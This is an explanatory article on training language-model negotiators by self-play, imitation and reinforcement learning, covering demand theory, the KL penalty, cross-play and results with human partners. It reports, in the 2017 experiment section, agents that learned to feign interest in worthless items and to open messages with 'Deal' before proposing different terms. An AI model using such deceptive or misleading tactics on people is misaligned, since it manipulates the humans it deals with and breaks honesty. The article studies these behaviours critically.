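# Self-play and AI-feedback training of language-model negotiators, and the demands they learn

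## How negotiation is set up as a training task

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can bargain as well as converse. The model receives a role, a goal and a private price limit in its instructions, then trades messages with another party until the two agree or give up. Researchers train models to do this better, often by having them negotiate thousands of times and adjusting them according to the deals they reach. The other party is frequently a copy of the model itself. The interest is partly commercial. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) points out that agents are starting to work in sales and procurement, where a weak negotiator gives up real value.

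A negotiator has to claim a good share for itself and still get the other side to agree. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call this tension by its traditional name, the "negotiator's dilemma". Training could push a model towards either goal, and which one may depend on who the model practised with and how heavily it was penalised for failed negotiations.

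### Dividing items and haggling over a price

Most experiments use one of two tasks. In item division, two parties share out a pile of objects. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, set out the rules that later studies borrowed. The pile holds a total of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each party has its own private point values for the objects, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each. Every kind of object is worth something to at least one party and some are worth something to both, so the parties cannot both score 10. They talk until one of them signals a deal, and then each separately writes down who gets what. Both score zero if their answers conflict or if the talks end without agreement.

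Suppose the pile is one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. Bob values the book at 2, each hat at 1 and each ball at 2. If Ann gets the book and both hats, she scores 10 and Bob scores 6. If she gives up one hat, they score 7 each. If they instead take three objects each, with Ann getting the book, a hat and a ball, she scores 7 and Bob scores only 5. This deal is not Pareto-optimal, which means that one party could gain without the other losing. Giving Ann's ball to Bob would raise his score by 2 and leave hers unchanged.

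The same game can be made more cooperative or more competitive by changing the reward. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) set each player's reward to X + λY, where X is the player's own score and Y is the other player's. When λ is 0, each player is rewarded only for their own score, as in the ordinary game. When λ is 1, both players receive the sum of the two scores (16 in the deal where Ann gets 10 and Bob gets 6). When λ is −1, any gain in one player's reward is an equal loss in the other's.

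The other common task is haggling over a single price. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, give the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer can get on the open market for $2.00 and the seller can sell there for $1.00. These are their **reservation prices**, the worst price each can accept without being worse off than with no deal. The one-dollar gap between them is the **surplus**. Any price inside the gap benefits both, and the exact price determines only how they split the dollar.

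In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) write the buyer's reservation price as b, the seller's as s and the agreed price as p. The buyer's **surplus share** is (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's is (p − s)/(b − s), so the two add up to one. If b is $2 and s is $1, a price of $1.50 gives each party half the surplus, and a price of $1.20 gives the buyer 80%.

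A **demand** is the share of the available value that a negotiator asks for. A rice seller who opens at $1.90 is demanding 90% of the surplus, though it usually can't know this because the buyer's limit is private. Sellers often make a high first offer, called an **opening anchor**, to pull the final price towards it. In about 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generate, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so there is no surplus to divide and the right outcome is to walk away.

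Some set-ups mix the two tasks. Tabacof and Joglekar have sellers negotiate contracts of seven to ten terms. The parties want opposite things on some terms and each has its own preferred option on others, so they can gain by trading concessions, much as Ann and Bob can with the balls.

During training, a program has to identify who offered what. This is hard in free conversation because a price in a sentence may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore have the model make binding offers through a separate command and use ordinary messages for persuasion. Liu and colleagues also require a tagged price with each offer. The program can then calculate the score without a human or another model judging the conversation.

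### Why a larger share can pay less

The **deal rate** is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. Surplus share leaves it out, because a negotiation that fails has no price and therefore no share. To see how well a negotiator does overall one also needs the **no-deal payoff**, the reward in training when the talks fail. Measuring payoffs as fractions of the surplus,

average payoff = deal rate × average surplus share + (1 − deal rate) × no-deal payoff.

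One hypothetical rice seller settles for a mid-range price and nearly always closes the sale, while another holds out for $1.80 and loses half its customers.

| Seller | Surplus share when it closes | Deal rate | Average payoff if failure pays 0 | Average payoff if failure costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.50 | 95% | 0.475 | 0.46 |
| Tough | 0.80 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The tough seller scores much higher on surplus share but earns less on average. To catch up, it would have to close about 59% of its negotiations if the no-deal payoff were 0, and about 69% if it were −0.3. The researcher therefore sets how heavily toughness is penalized by choosing the no-deal payoff. An average over completed deals leaves out the failures, so it is a poor measure on its own. Tabacof and Joglekar report several measures side by side because the payoff on completed deals can rise while the overall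 score falls.

Training setups differ in how they score a failed negotiation. Liu and colleagues give their buyer zero for failure, the same as for paying its entire budget, and −1 for offering more than the budget. Tabacof and Joglekar give their seller −0.3 for failure, on a scale where its worst possible contract scores 0 and its best scores 1, so any contract scores higher than none and the seller never has a reason to walk away. Bergemann and colleagues set the outcome part of the reward to zero both for failure and for a deal that breaks the agent's own limit, so that part gives the agent no reason to prefer walking away to a losing deal.

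### The Nash demand game

Economists had a simple model of demands long before anyone trained a language model to negotiate. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, modelled negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each player chooses its own move. As Tang and Xu (2025) describe it in *Two-Person Cooperative Games with δ-Rationality*, each player first picks a threat, and the players then tell each other their threats. Next, each decides on a demand. If both demands can be met together, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, each must carry out its threat.

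The simplest version leaves out the threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes it as dividing a cake. Two players each name an amount at the same time. If the total fits within the cake, they get those amounts, and otherwise both get nothing. With ten slices, demands of 6 and 4 succeed, demands of 6 and 5 fail, and demands of 5 and 3 succeed but waste two slices. Any pair of demands that uses up the cake exactly is an equilibrium, so the rules alone do not single out an even split.

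Some training set-ups come close to this game, even though it is a crude model of haggling, with no conversation and no second chance. In the one that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use, the buyer and seller each submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the rice buyer bids $1.40 and the seller asks $1.30. The buyer is claiming 60 cents of the surplus and the seller 30, a total of 90 cents, which fits within the dollar, so they trade at $1.35. The bid reaches the ask exactly when the two claims fit within the surplus, which is Nash's condition. Unlike in Nash's game, the midpoint rule splits the 10 cents nobody claimed, and the parties can try again after a failed round, up to a fixed limit.

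### Three ways to improve a negotiator

The most direct method is imitation, in which the model is trained on records of negotiations to predict what the negotiator wrote at each turn. Lewis and colleagues started from conversations between people, while Bergemann and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, generate them. The model learns what negotiators tend to do, including what they do badly, unless the researchers first remove the poor examples.

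Another approach gives the model advice instead of changing its weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023), two models haggle over the price of a balloon, between $10 and $20. A third model, the critic, then reads the transcript and writes three suggestions for one of the players, such as stressing how rare the balloon is. The earlier games and the advice go into that player's prompt for the next game, while its opponent starts afresh. Because the weights stay the same, the lesson lasts only as long as it remains in the prompt. The critic's advice is one form of **AI feedback**, a language model's judgement of a negotiation. Another is a numerical score, which a training algorithm can use as a reward.

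In reinforcement learning, the model negotiates, a program calculates a reward from the result, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the moves in high-reward negotiations more likely. Nobody marks which sentence or offer earned the reward. Several recent studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In the version that Bergemann and colleagues use, the model plays the same scenario eight times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If seven attempts earn 0.4 and one earns 0.8, the update favours whatever the model did in the attempt that earned 0.8. If all eight fail and earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them because no attempt differs from the average.

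Researchers often combine methods. Lewis et al. and Bergemann et al. both train their models first by imitation, so that they can negotiate sensibly, and then by reinforcement learning.

### Three meanings of self-play

Self-play is negotiation between copies of one model. The term goes back to programs such as AlphaGo, which improved at the board game Go by playing against themselves. Negotiation papers use it for three different procedures.

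Lewis and colleagues train a negotiating model against a frozen copy. In this kind of **fixed-opponent training**, both parties start from the same model, trained on human conversations, but only the learner's weights change. The frozen copy gives the learner a stable target, but the learner can come to depend on that opponent's particular behavior.

When both copies learn, the procedure is called **joint training**. Miceli-Barone and colleagues do this by using a single set of weights to play both buyer and seller, so each update changes the learner and its opponent at once. As the buyer becomes harder to persuade, the seller learns against a harder opponent, and vice versa.

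Self-play can also produce dialogues for a model to imitate. Liao and colleagues have two copies of a model play 500 games, then train the model to imitate the dialogues that scored above the average. They repeat this for up to ten rounds. The model doesn't learn during the games, but the updated model plays both sides in the next round, so the opponent changes along with the learner. Bergemann and colleagues use separate models for playing and learning. DeepSeek-R1 negotiates with itself, and Qwen3 learns from the transcripts.

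Some authors use "self-play" more broadly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for example, also apply it to tests in which an untrained model plays both roles and no learning takes place.

### The KL penalty

A reward based on the deal doesn't measure the quality of the model's English. During reinforcement learning, the model might move towards wording that works on its training partner but reads strangely to everyone else, a problem known as **language drift**. A common safeguard is the **KL penalty**, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. At each step, the model and a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, each assign a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different.

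If only two continuations are possible, a plain one and an odd one, the reference model might give them probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the model in training has moved to 50% each. The distance between the two models is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Tabacof and Joglekar weight the penalty at 0.04, so it would be about 0.02 at this step. Bergemann and colleagues use 0.05 for their smaller model and 0.005 for their larger one, and give the purpose as "preserving language quality". But the penalty can restrain demands as well as style, because prices are tokens too. A model that starts asking for $1.90 where the reference model would have asked for $1.50 is penalized just as it would be for an odd phrase.

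### Conventions and cross-play

Two agents that learn together can do well because they have settled on a **convention**, one of several workable ways of dividing value or signalling. A convention works only if both agents follow it, so it doesn't help with a partner who follows a different one. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives languages as an example, since English works as well as French if both parties speak the same one.

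In the cake game, for example, the agents in one training run settle on 6 slices for the seller and 4 for the buyer, while those in a second run settle on 4 for the seller and 6 for the buyer. Within either run every negotiation succeeds, and an agent that plays both roles equally often averages 5 slices. When a seller from the first run meets a buyer from the second, both demand 6 slices and get nothing. When a seller from the second run meets a buyer from the first, both demand 4 and two slices go to waste. Across these two pairings, the average falls from 5 slices to 2.

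**Cross-play** is a test that pairs agents that did not train together. Researchers usually show the results in a grid. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which applies the test to driving agents, puts each agent with its own training partner on the diagonal and the mixed pairs elsewhere. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, recommend cross-play as an inexpensive substitute for testing with people. They argue that if separate runs of one training method can't coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with agents from a different method, let alone with humans. Success is weaker evidence than failure, since runs that start from the same model and data may share habits that an outsider lacks.

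## What theory predicts about learned demands

### The best demand against a fixed partner

In fixed-opponent training, the partner's behaviour stays the same, so the learner faces only a trade-off between the size of a demand and its chance of acceptance. If P(d) is the probability that the partner accepts a demand of d, and a failed negotiation has a payoff of zero, the average payoff is d × P(d). Reinforcement learning moves the model towards the demand that maximises this product, known as the **best response** to that partner.

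In a simple example, a learner splits 10 points with a partner whose private minimum is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. A demand of d leaves the partner 10 − d, so the partner accepts with probability 1 − d/10. The learner's average payoff is d(1 − d/10), which peaks at d = 5. At that demand, the learner closes half its deals and averages 2.5 points. Demanding 7 would succeed 30% of the time and average 2.1 points, as would demanding 3, which would succeed 70% of the time. The learner ends up demanding half the points because that maximizes its average payoff given this partner's acceptance curve, even though the reward contains nothing about fairness.

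Another partner always accepts demands up to 7. Beyond 7, its probability of accepting falls linearly, to zero at 10. A demand of 7 always earns 7, while a demand of 8 succeeds two times in three and earns 5.3 on average, so the best demand is 7. Training against this partner gives the agent no information about other partners' limits. If it then meets one that never accepts more than 6, it earns nothing, where a demand of 6 would have earned 6.

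Even a modest minority of tougher partners in the training pool should lower the demand a negotiator learns. Suppose half the partners accept demands up to 7 and the other half only up to 6. Demanding 7 then yields 3.5 on average, while demanding 6 always yields 6. The higher demand yields more on average only if more than six in seven partners accept it.

### What a failed negotiation costs

If the payoff for no deal is n instead of zero, the average payoff becomes d × P(d) + n × (1 − P(d)). For the partner whose acceptance probability is 1 − d/10, the best demand is 5 + n/2. A no-deal penalty of 3 (n = −3) therefore lowers the demand from 5 to 3.5 and raises the deal rate from 50% to 65%. Relative to the pie, that penalty is the same size as Tabacof and Joglekar's.

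The same penalty has no effect on a learner whose partner always accepts demands up to 7. That learner already closes every deal, so its best demand stays at 7. Only a no-deal payoff above 4 would change that demand. The learner would then ask for more, because it would lose little if the deal failed. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on whether the learner was already risking a failed deal.

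Setting the no-deal payoff to zero is also a choice, and it doesn't fit a seller who has another customer waiting. If that fallback is worth 2 points, the best demand against the first customer is 6, and a model trained with a no-deal payoff of zero will ask for one point too little. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into reinforcement learning terms, notes that the designer has to specify this fallback and "usually leaves [it] implicit".

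### When both parties learn

Joint training removes the fixed acceptance curve, because each party's best demand depends on what the other is learning to demand. In Nash's demand game, every exact division of the pie is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its demand alone. If the pie is 10, for example, a buyer's demand of 3 and a seller's demand of 7 are best replies to each other. Even demands of 10 and 10 are an equilibrium, because both parties get nothing and neither can do better by lowering only its own demand.

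In the 1953 version of his paper, Nash wrote that the game "will generally have an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points" (quoted in Duman and Trockel's *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, 2020). His remedy was to let demands that add up to slightly more than 10 still succeed sometimes, with a probability that drops steeply as the excess grows. At 7 and 3, asking for a little more adds the same risk of failure whichever party does it, but the seller would lose 7 points in a failure and the buyer only 3. The buyer therefore has more reason to raise its demand, and the seller more reason to lower its own, until both have the same amount to lose. As the allowed excess shrinks to zero, only 5 and 5 survives. It is also the division with the largest product of the two payoffs, 25 compared with 21 for 7 and 3.

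*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) derives an even split from a similar trade-off. Each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. A 50–50 split is the only equilibrium when the two players are similar, but a more risk-averse player gets less.

Duman and Trockel think Nash's argument supports much less than economists have taken from it. The blur singles out the even split because it treats both players alike. If the seller's payoff falls more slowly than the buyer's as their demands overshoot, the blur singles out a division that favours the seller. Duman and Trockel prove that a suitably lopsided blur can single out any efficient division, including 7 and 3. I find no obvious reason why the randomness in a training run should be symmetrical between buyer and seller, so two learners may not end up at 5 and 5.

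Studies of learning in the demand game suggest that agents settle on stable demands, but not always the same ones. In fictitious play, a simple learning rule, each player makes the best reply to the record of the other's past demands. Younghwan In (2014), in *Fictitious play property of the Nash demand game*, proved that almost every such process converges to an equilibrium in which each player makes a single demand. The equilibrium they reach depends on the early record. A seller who has mostly met demands of 3 asks for 7, which gives the buyer a reason to keep asking for 3.

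In *The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games*, Freeborn (2022) measured how widely outcomes can vary by simulating two learners who begin with two possible demands, everything or nothing. The learners occasionally invent new demands at random and repeat each demand in proportion to the reward it has brought. Over 10,000 runs of 100,000 turns each, the average demand on a pie of 10 points was 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Players' average demands fell between 4 and 6 only 49% of the time, and the two players together collected about 8.5 of the 10 points.

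Freeborn attributes much of the inequality to early luck. If one player succeeds a few times with a high demand, it repeats that demand, and the other player then earns rewards only for demands that fit within what is left. By the time either might try something else, both have almost stopped inventing new demands. Making the learners forget some of their past successes raised the share of average demands between 4 and 6 to 66%. Early events also matter in the ultimatum game, where one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) shows that, for one learning algorithm, the responder's final share is the lowest offer it sees in the first few steps.

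A single model that plays both roles can learn to divide points unevenly, even though it is bargaining with itself. In the evolutionary models Freeborn reviews, a single population where anyone can meet anyone usually settles on the even split, because players who all demand 7 make incompatible demands and players who all demand 3 waste points. With two recognisable types of player, however, one type can learn to demand 7 and the other to demand 3. A language model's prompt specifies whether it is the buyer or the seller, so it can learn a separate demand for each role even though both use the same weights.

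### Pairing agents from different runs

Suppose run A settles on 7 for the seller and 3 for the buyer, while run B settles on 5 for each. Cross-play gives the following payoffs, with the seller's first.

| | Buyer from run A (demands 3) | Buyer from run B (demands 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller from run A (demands 7) | 7 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
| Seller from run B (demands 5) | 5 and 3 | 5 and 5 |

As in the cake example, one mixed pair asks for too much in total and gets nothing, while the other asks for too little and leaves 2 points unclaimed. The buyer from run B learned the even split, but it still drops from 5 points to nothing when it meets a seller that learned to ask for 7. The buyer from run A earns 3 with either seller because its demand is low enough to be compatible with both of theirs.

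Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called a game's equilibria interchangeable if combining one player's strategy from any equilibrium with the other player's strategy from any other always produces an equilibrium. In the demand game, such combinations often aren't equilibria. If the seller demands 5 and the buyer 3, either could gain by asking for more. If the seller demands 7 and the buyer 5, either could gain by asking for less. Nash noted that two-player zero-sum games always have interchangeable equilibria.

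### Why the zero-sum guarantee fails

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Chess and two-player poker are examples, and self-play has had some of its best-known successes in these games. At an equilibrium, the opponent is already doing as well for itself as it can, which leaves the learner with as little as possible, so the learner will do at least as well against any other opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone. Self-play that reaches an equilibrium therefore produces an agent that new opponents cannot exploit, even though it has trained only against itself.

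In bargaining, a partner can hurt both the learner and itself, as the buyer from run B does when it demands 5 when the seller demands 7. The equilibrium in run A guarantees the seller 7 points only if the buyer makes its best reply, and a buyer trained in another run may not.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) measures the danger as **vulnerability**, the agent's payoff with its training partners minus its payoff with the worst partners in some chosen set. If the set contains only the two buyers in the table, the seller from run A has a vulnerability of 7 and the seller from run B has 0. If it contains every possible buyer, including one who demands all 10 points, the run B seller's vulnerability rises to 5. No demand guarantees a positive payoff against every buyer, so looking for an unexploitable strategy gives a negotiator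 very little guidance.

A researcher could restore the guarantee by making the reward zero-sum, as Liao and colleagues do when they set λ to −1. Each agent's reward is then its own score minus its partner's. A demand of 5 is safe, because it can succeed only if the partner gets no more than 5. But a failed negotiation gives the same reward as an even deal, so the agents have little reason to agree.

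Algorithms that explicitly compute equilibria have the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Nash-Q learning, in which each learner repeatedly calculates an equilibrium and updates its estimates from the payoffs there. Its convergence proof requires every situation met in training to have either an outcome that is best for all players or a saddle point, the kind of equilibrium found in zero-sum games. No division of a pie is best for both parties, so bargaining over one doesn't meet the first condition. When there are several equilibria, the learners may base their updates on different ones and fail to converge.

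The board game Diplomacy provides some evidence that this matters in practice. Players compete for territory but need each other's support to win it. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data, on a version of the game without messages. DORA was superhuman in the two-player game, which is zero-sum. In the seven-player game, a single DORA agent among agents built from human data did no better than average, while a single human-data agent among DORA agents lost by a wide margin. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that even unlimited computing power would not solve this, because people use only a small subset of the conventions that self-play might find. The contrast between the two-player and seven-player results is what the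 theory predicts, though Diplomacy is very different from haggling over rice.

### Assumptions that language models may break

The learners in these theoretical models start with no information about how people usually divide things, whereas language models start from human text, which is full of haggling and splitting the difference. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain against copies of themselves, without negotiation training, while both sides knew both reservation prices. Any price between the two reservation prices could have been an equilibrium, yet the buyer's average payoff was between 50% and 56% of the surplus for all five models, and at least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal. Separate training runs that start from such models may therefore share a convention from the outset, which would make the mismatch in the table less likely.

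This fits the view in *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf, 2018) that bargaining conventions can grow out of both learning and focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone. Half the surplus is an obvious focal point when the parties are dividing money, but less obvious when they value things differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that reasonable principles can then recommend different deals, and its experiments show cooperation breaking down between agents that follow different principles. In the earlier example of the book, hats and balls, giving Ann the book and both hats produces the largest total score, while giving Bob one of the hats makes the scores equal. An agent for Ann that learned to maximise the total and an agent for Bob that learned to equalise the scores would both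 claim the second hat, and both would score zero.

Agents that start from a model of human play may also drift away from it during training. Bakhtin and colleagues found that starting self-play from such a model was not enough to keep Diplomacy agents compatible with people, so they added a KL penalty for moving away from human play. In a tournament with 62 people, two versions of the resulting agent earned the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games.

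A penalty that pulls learners towards a reference strategy can determine how they divide the pie. *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games* (Kamp, Liebman and Fish, 2025) simulated learners with such a penalty in the ultimatum game. The responder's final share ranged from 5% to 80% across the experiments, depending on the initial strategies and the settings. When the learning rate was small, every initial strategy led to the same division, set by the lower of the two players' reference points. The penalty was not the KL penalty, and the agents chose numbers instead of writing messages. Still, the result suggests that a learned demand may reflect the reference model as much as the reward.

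The theory also assumes that agents make good use of what they know, and untrained language models often don't. When only one party knows both reservation prices, standard theory predicts that the informed party will take most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite in all five models they tested. Uninformed sellers earned 62% to 68% of the surplus and uninformed buyers 58% to 70%. The uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's reservation price in about two thirds of trials, while the informed agents made smaller opening demands and conceded more. Bergemann and colleagues connect similar failures, such as accepting deals at a loss, to pre-training that rewards agreeableness. A learner trained against a frozen partner like this does best by demanding a lot, and it may go on to demand as much from partners who concede less.

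Training may not find the best response, because the algorithm learns only from demands the model tries. If the model asks for 5 points in all eight attempts at a scenario, the rewards provide no evidence that the partner would have accepted 7.

Most negotiations last for several turns, so an opening demand need not be final. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, and the model with the highest surplus share also had the highest deal rate. It opened far above its cost and then made concessions. The trade-off between a demand's size and its risk applies more directly to the least an agent will accept than to its opening offer. When delay shrinks the pie, the party that makes the first offer also has an advantage, and according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, no amount of training removes it. If two equally patient parties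 lose 10% of the pie with each rejected offer, the standard solution gives the first mover about 5.3 points out of 10, and if they lose half of it, about 6.7.

Bargaining over several turns also gives mismatched agents a chance to recover. A seller who asks for 7 and is refused could come down to 5, which the one-shot demand game does not allow. But an agent has to learn to do this, and self-play may offer little practice. Once two copies have settled on 7 and 3, the buyer stops refusing, and the seller no longer meets a partner who expects a different split.

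## Agents trained on human dialogues and tested on people

A negotiator trained only against copies of itself may never interact with a person during training. In their 2017 experiment, Lewis and colleagues trained their first model to imitate human conversations, and later tested their trained agents with human partners. The agent that did best against the imitation model closed far fewer deals with people than with that model.

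### The 2017 experiment

Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play the item-division game with each other. The workers could give up after ten turns. The resulting 5,808 dialogues covered 2,236 combinations of items and values. The workers agreed on a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points out of 10.

The imitation model was a small recurrent network, which reads a conversation one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Each dialogue provided two training examples, one from each worker's side. For each one, the model received that worker's item values and learned to predict every word of the conversation, including the other worker's. It wrote fluent messages, but Lewis and colleagues found it "overly willing to compromise".

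They then trained one copy by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy, over 4,086 simulated conversations. They froze the partner because the language drifted away from human English when both copies learned. The algorithm, called REINFORCE, gives credit to every word the learner produced once the conversation is over. For the word at position t in a conversation of length T, the credit is

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ),

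where r is the learner's score, μ is the running average of its past scores and γ is 0.95. If the learner scores 8 when its average is 6, the last word gets a credit of 2 and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.2. A score of 4 would give the same words negative credit, making them less likely to recur. After every four of these updates, the learner also did one round of ordinary imitation on the human dialogues.

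Lewis and colleagues also had agents plan ahead during a negotiation. Before each turn, the agent drafts 10 candidate messages and simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each one. It can write both sides of these simulations because it learned to predict both workers' words. It then sends the message with the highest average simulated score. Planning needs no further training, so they could add it to either the imitation model or the reinforcement-learning model.

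The table gives the agent's average score first and its partner's second. A failed negotiation counts as zero except in the last column.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deal rate | Score against people | Deal rate | Score against people, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
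| Imitation with planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

Against the imitation model, the agent with both improvements scored nearly twice as many points as its partner and almost always reached a deal. Against people, it scored only slightly higher than they did, 4.6 to 4.2 on average, and more than four in ten negotiations failed. The plain imitation agent averaged 4.7 against people, so harder bargaining did not raise the agent's average score. It did lower people's average score, from 5.8 with the imitation agent to 4.2 with the toughest one.

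Lewis and colleagues write that their goal-driven agents outperformed imitation in conversations with people. This holds for completed deals, where the average score rises from 6.2 for plain imitation to 8.0 for reinforcement learning with planning. When failed negotiations are included, only the imitation model with planning beats plain imitation, and reinforcement learning alone does worse. Plain imitation scores 4.7 and reinforcement learning with planning scores 4.6, but the table has no error bars and the difference is probably meaningless. The rankings are still a reason for caution about simulated tests, because the agent that came first against the imitation model came third against people, and the one that came last came second.

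### Repeated demands and feigned interest

The toughest agent's conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent. Much of the extra length came from the goal-driven agents' tendency to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the imitation model, which eventually gave in, but people often walked away without a deal, even though this earned them no points. Lewis and colleagues' explanation is that many people prefer zero points to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, and the simulated partner didn't capture this preference.

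People also had little to lose by walking away. The workers who supplied the training dialogues earned $0.15 per conversation, plus $0.05 for a maximum score. If the test paid on similar terms, a worker offered 4 points lost no money by refusing. A buyer who needs the goods might put up with a more stubborn seller, so the 57.2% deal rate may not apply to negotiations with real stakes.

One of the agents' subtler tactics was to ask for items that were worthless to them and then give those items up. In one conversation, the pile held four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 to the person's 6. Lewis and colleagues describe this as feigning interest in worthless items to "compromise" on them later, and conclude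 that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The tactic worked, but the transcripts don't show that the agent represented what the person believed. A search for high-scoring messages could find the same opening because large demands followed by concessions tend to score well.

People were also annoyed by the toughest agent's habit of beginning a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposing different terms. In the human dialogues, such phrases usually came near the end and were rarely followed by more haggling, so the agent may have learned that they make an offer more likely to be accepted. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) found similar behaviour only in agents that used planning, which suggests that it came from searching for replies that would work on a simulated partner.

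Yarats and Lewis also tried to reduce the repetition. Their model first picks one of 50 learned message types, which capture what a message proposes, and then writes the wording. Reinforcement learning changes only the choice of type. The agent repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, down from 12%.

Yarats and Lewis's results with people are more favourable to reinforcement learning than the 2017 ones. They collected 1,415 conversations, including some between two people. Against people, the new model's average score was 5.42 after imitation and 6.26 after reinforcement learning. A word-by-word model like the 2017 one also improved, from 5.30 to 6.01. People paired with each other averaged 6.64, and the new model with planning averaged 7.45. Yarats and Lewis don't give deal rates, so it's unclear whether people walked away less often or the agents got more from the deals they closed. The conflict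 with the earlier study is a reason not to conclude that reinforcement learning always hurts performance with human partners.

### Training against partners who refuse

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the dialogues that the simulated partner imitates. About 80% of them end in agreement, so a model trained on them tends to agree whatever the terms. In one example, the partner valued the single hat at 7 points, each of the three balls at 1 and the two books at nothing. The learner asked for the hat and the balls, and the partner said "deal". The partner got only the books and scored 0, the same as if the talks had failed, while the learner scored 8.

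An agent in this position has little incentive to learn to compromise. When Chawla and colleagues paired two copies of the trained agent, both kept repeating their demands and the negotiation stalled.

They therefore trained six agents on the same game, varying the reward and the frozen training partner. Three agents maximised their own points. The other three received a fairness reward equal to their own points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two scores. Under the fairness reward, winning 8 to 2 is worth 3.5 and a 6–6 split is worth 6. The training partner was one of three models: the imitation model, a self-interested agent already trained against it, or an agent already trained with the fairness reward. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, so a learner that failed to reach a deal with a stubborn partner earned zero.

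Each agent then negotiated with nearly 100 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Failures count as zero in these averages.

| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Failed negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Own points | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Own points | Self-interested agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
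| Fairness | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fairness | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fairness | Self-interested agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The first row shows the 2017 training method. With the same reward, replacing the soft training partner with a self-interested one roughly halved the failures. Best-response theory predicts this, since the agent now lost deals in training when it demanded too much. In completed deals, the agent's average score fell from 6.96 to 6.54, while the person's rose from 5.86 to 6.85. With the fairness reward, failures were rare whichever partner the agent had trained with.

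Chawla and colleagues call the self-interested agent with the self-interested partner superior to the other variants. The evidence for this is good on the human side, but the agents' own points did not differ significantly. The standard errors for the first and third rows are 0.39 and 0.28, so the 0.32-point gap between those agents is well within sampling error. With scores this variable, detecting a half-point difference reliably would take roughly 700 conversations per agent. Deal rates are easier to compare at this sample size, and they differed significantly among the three agents that maximised their own points.

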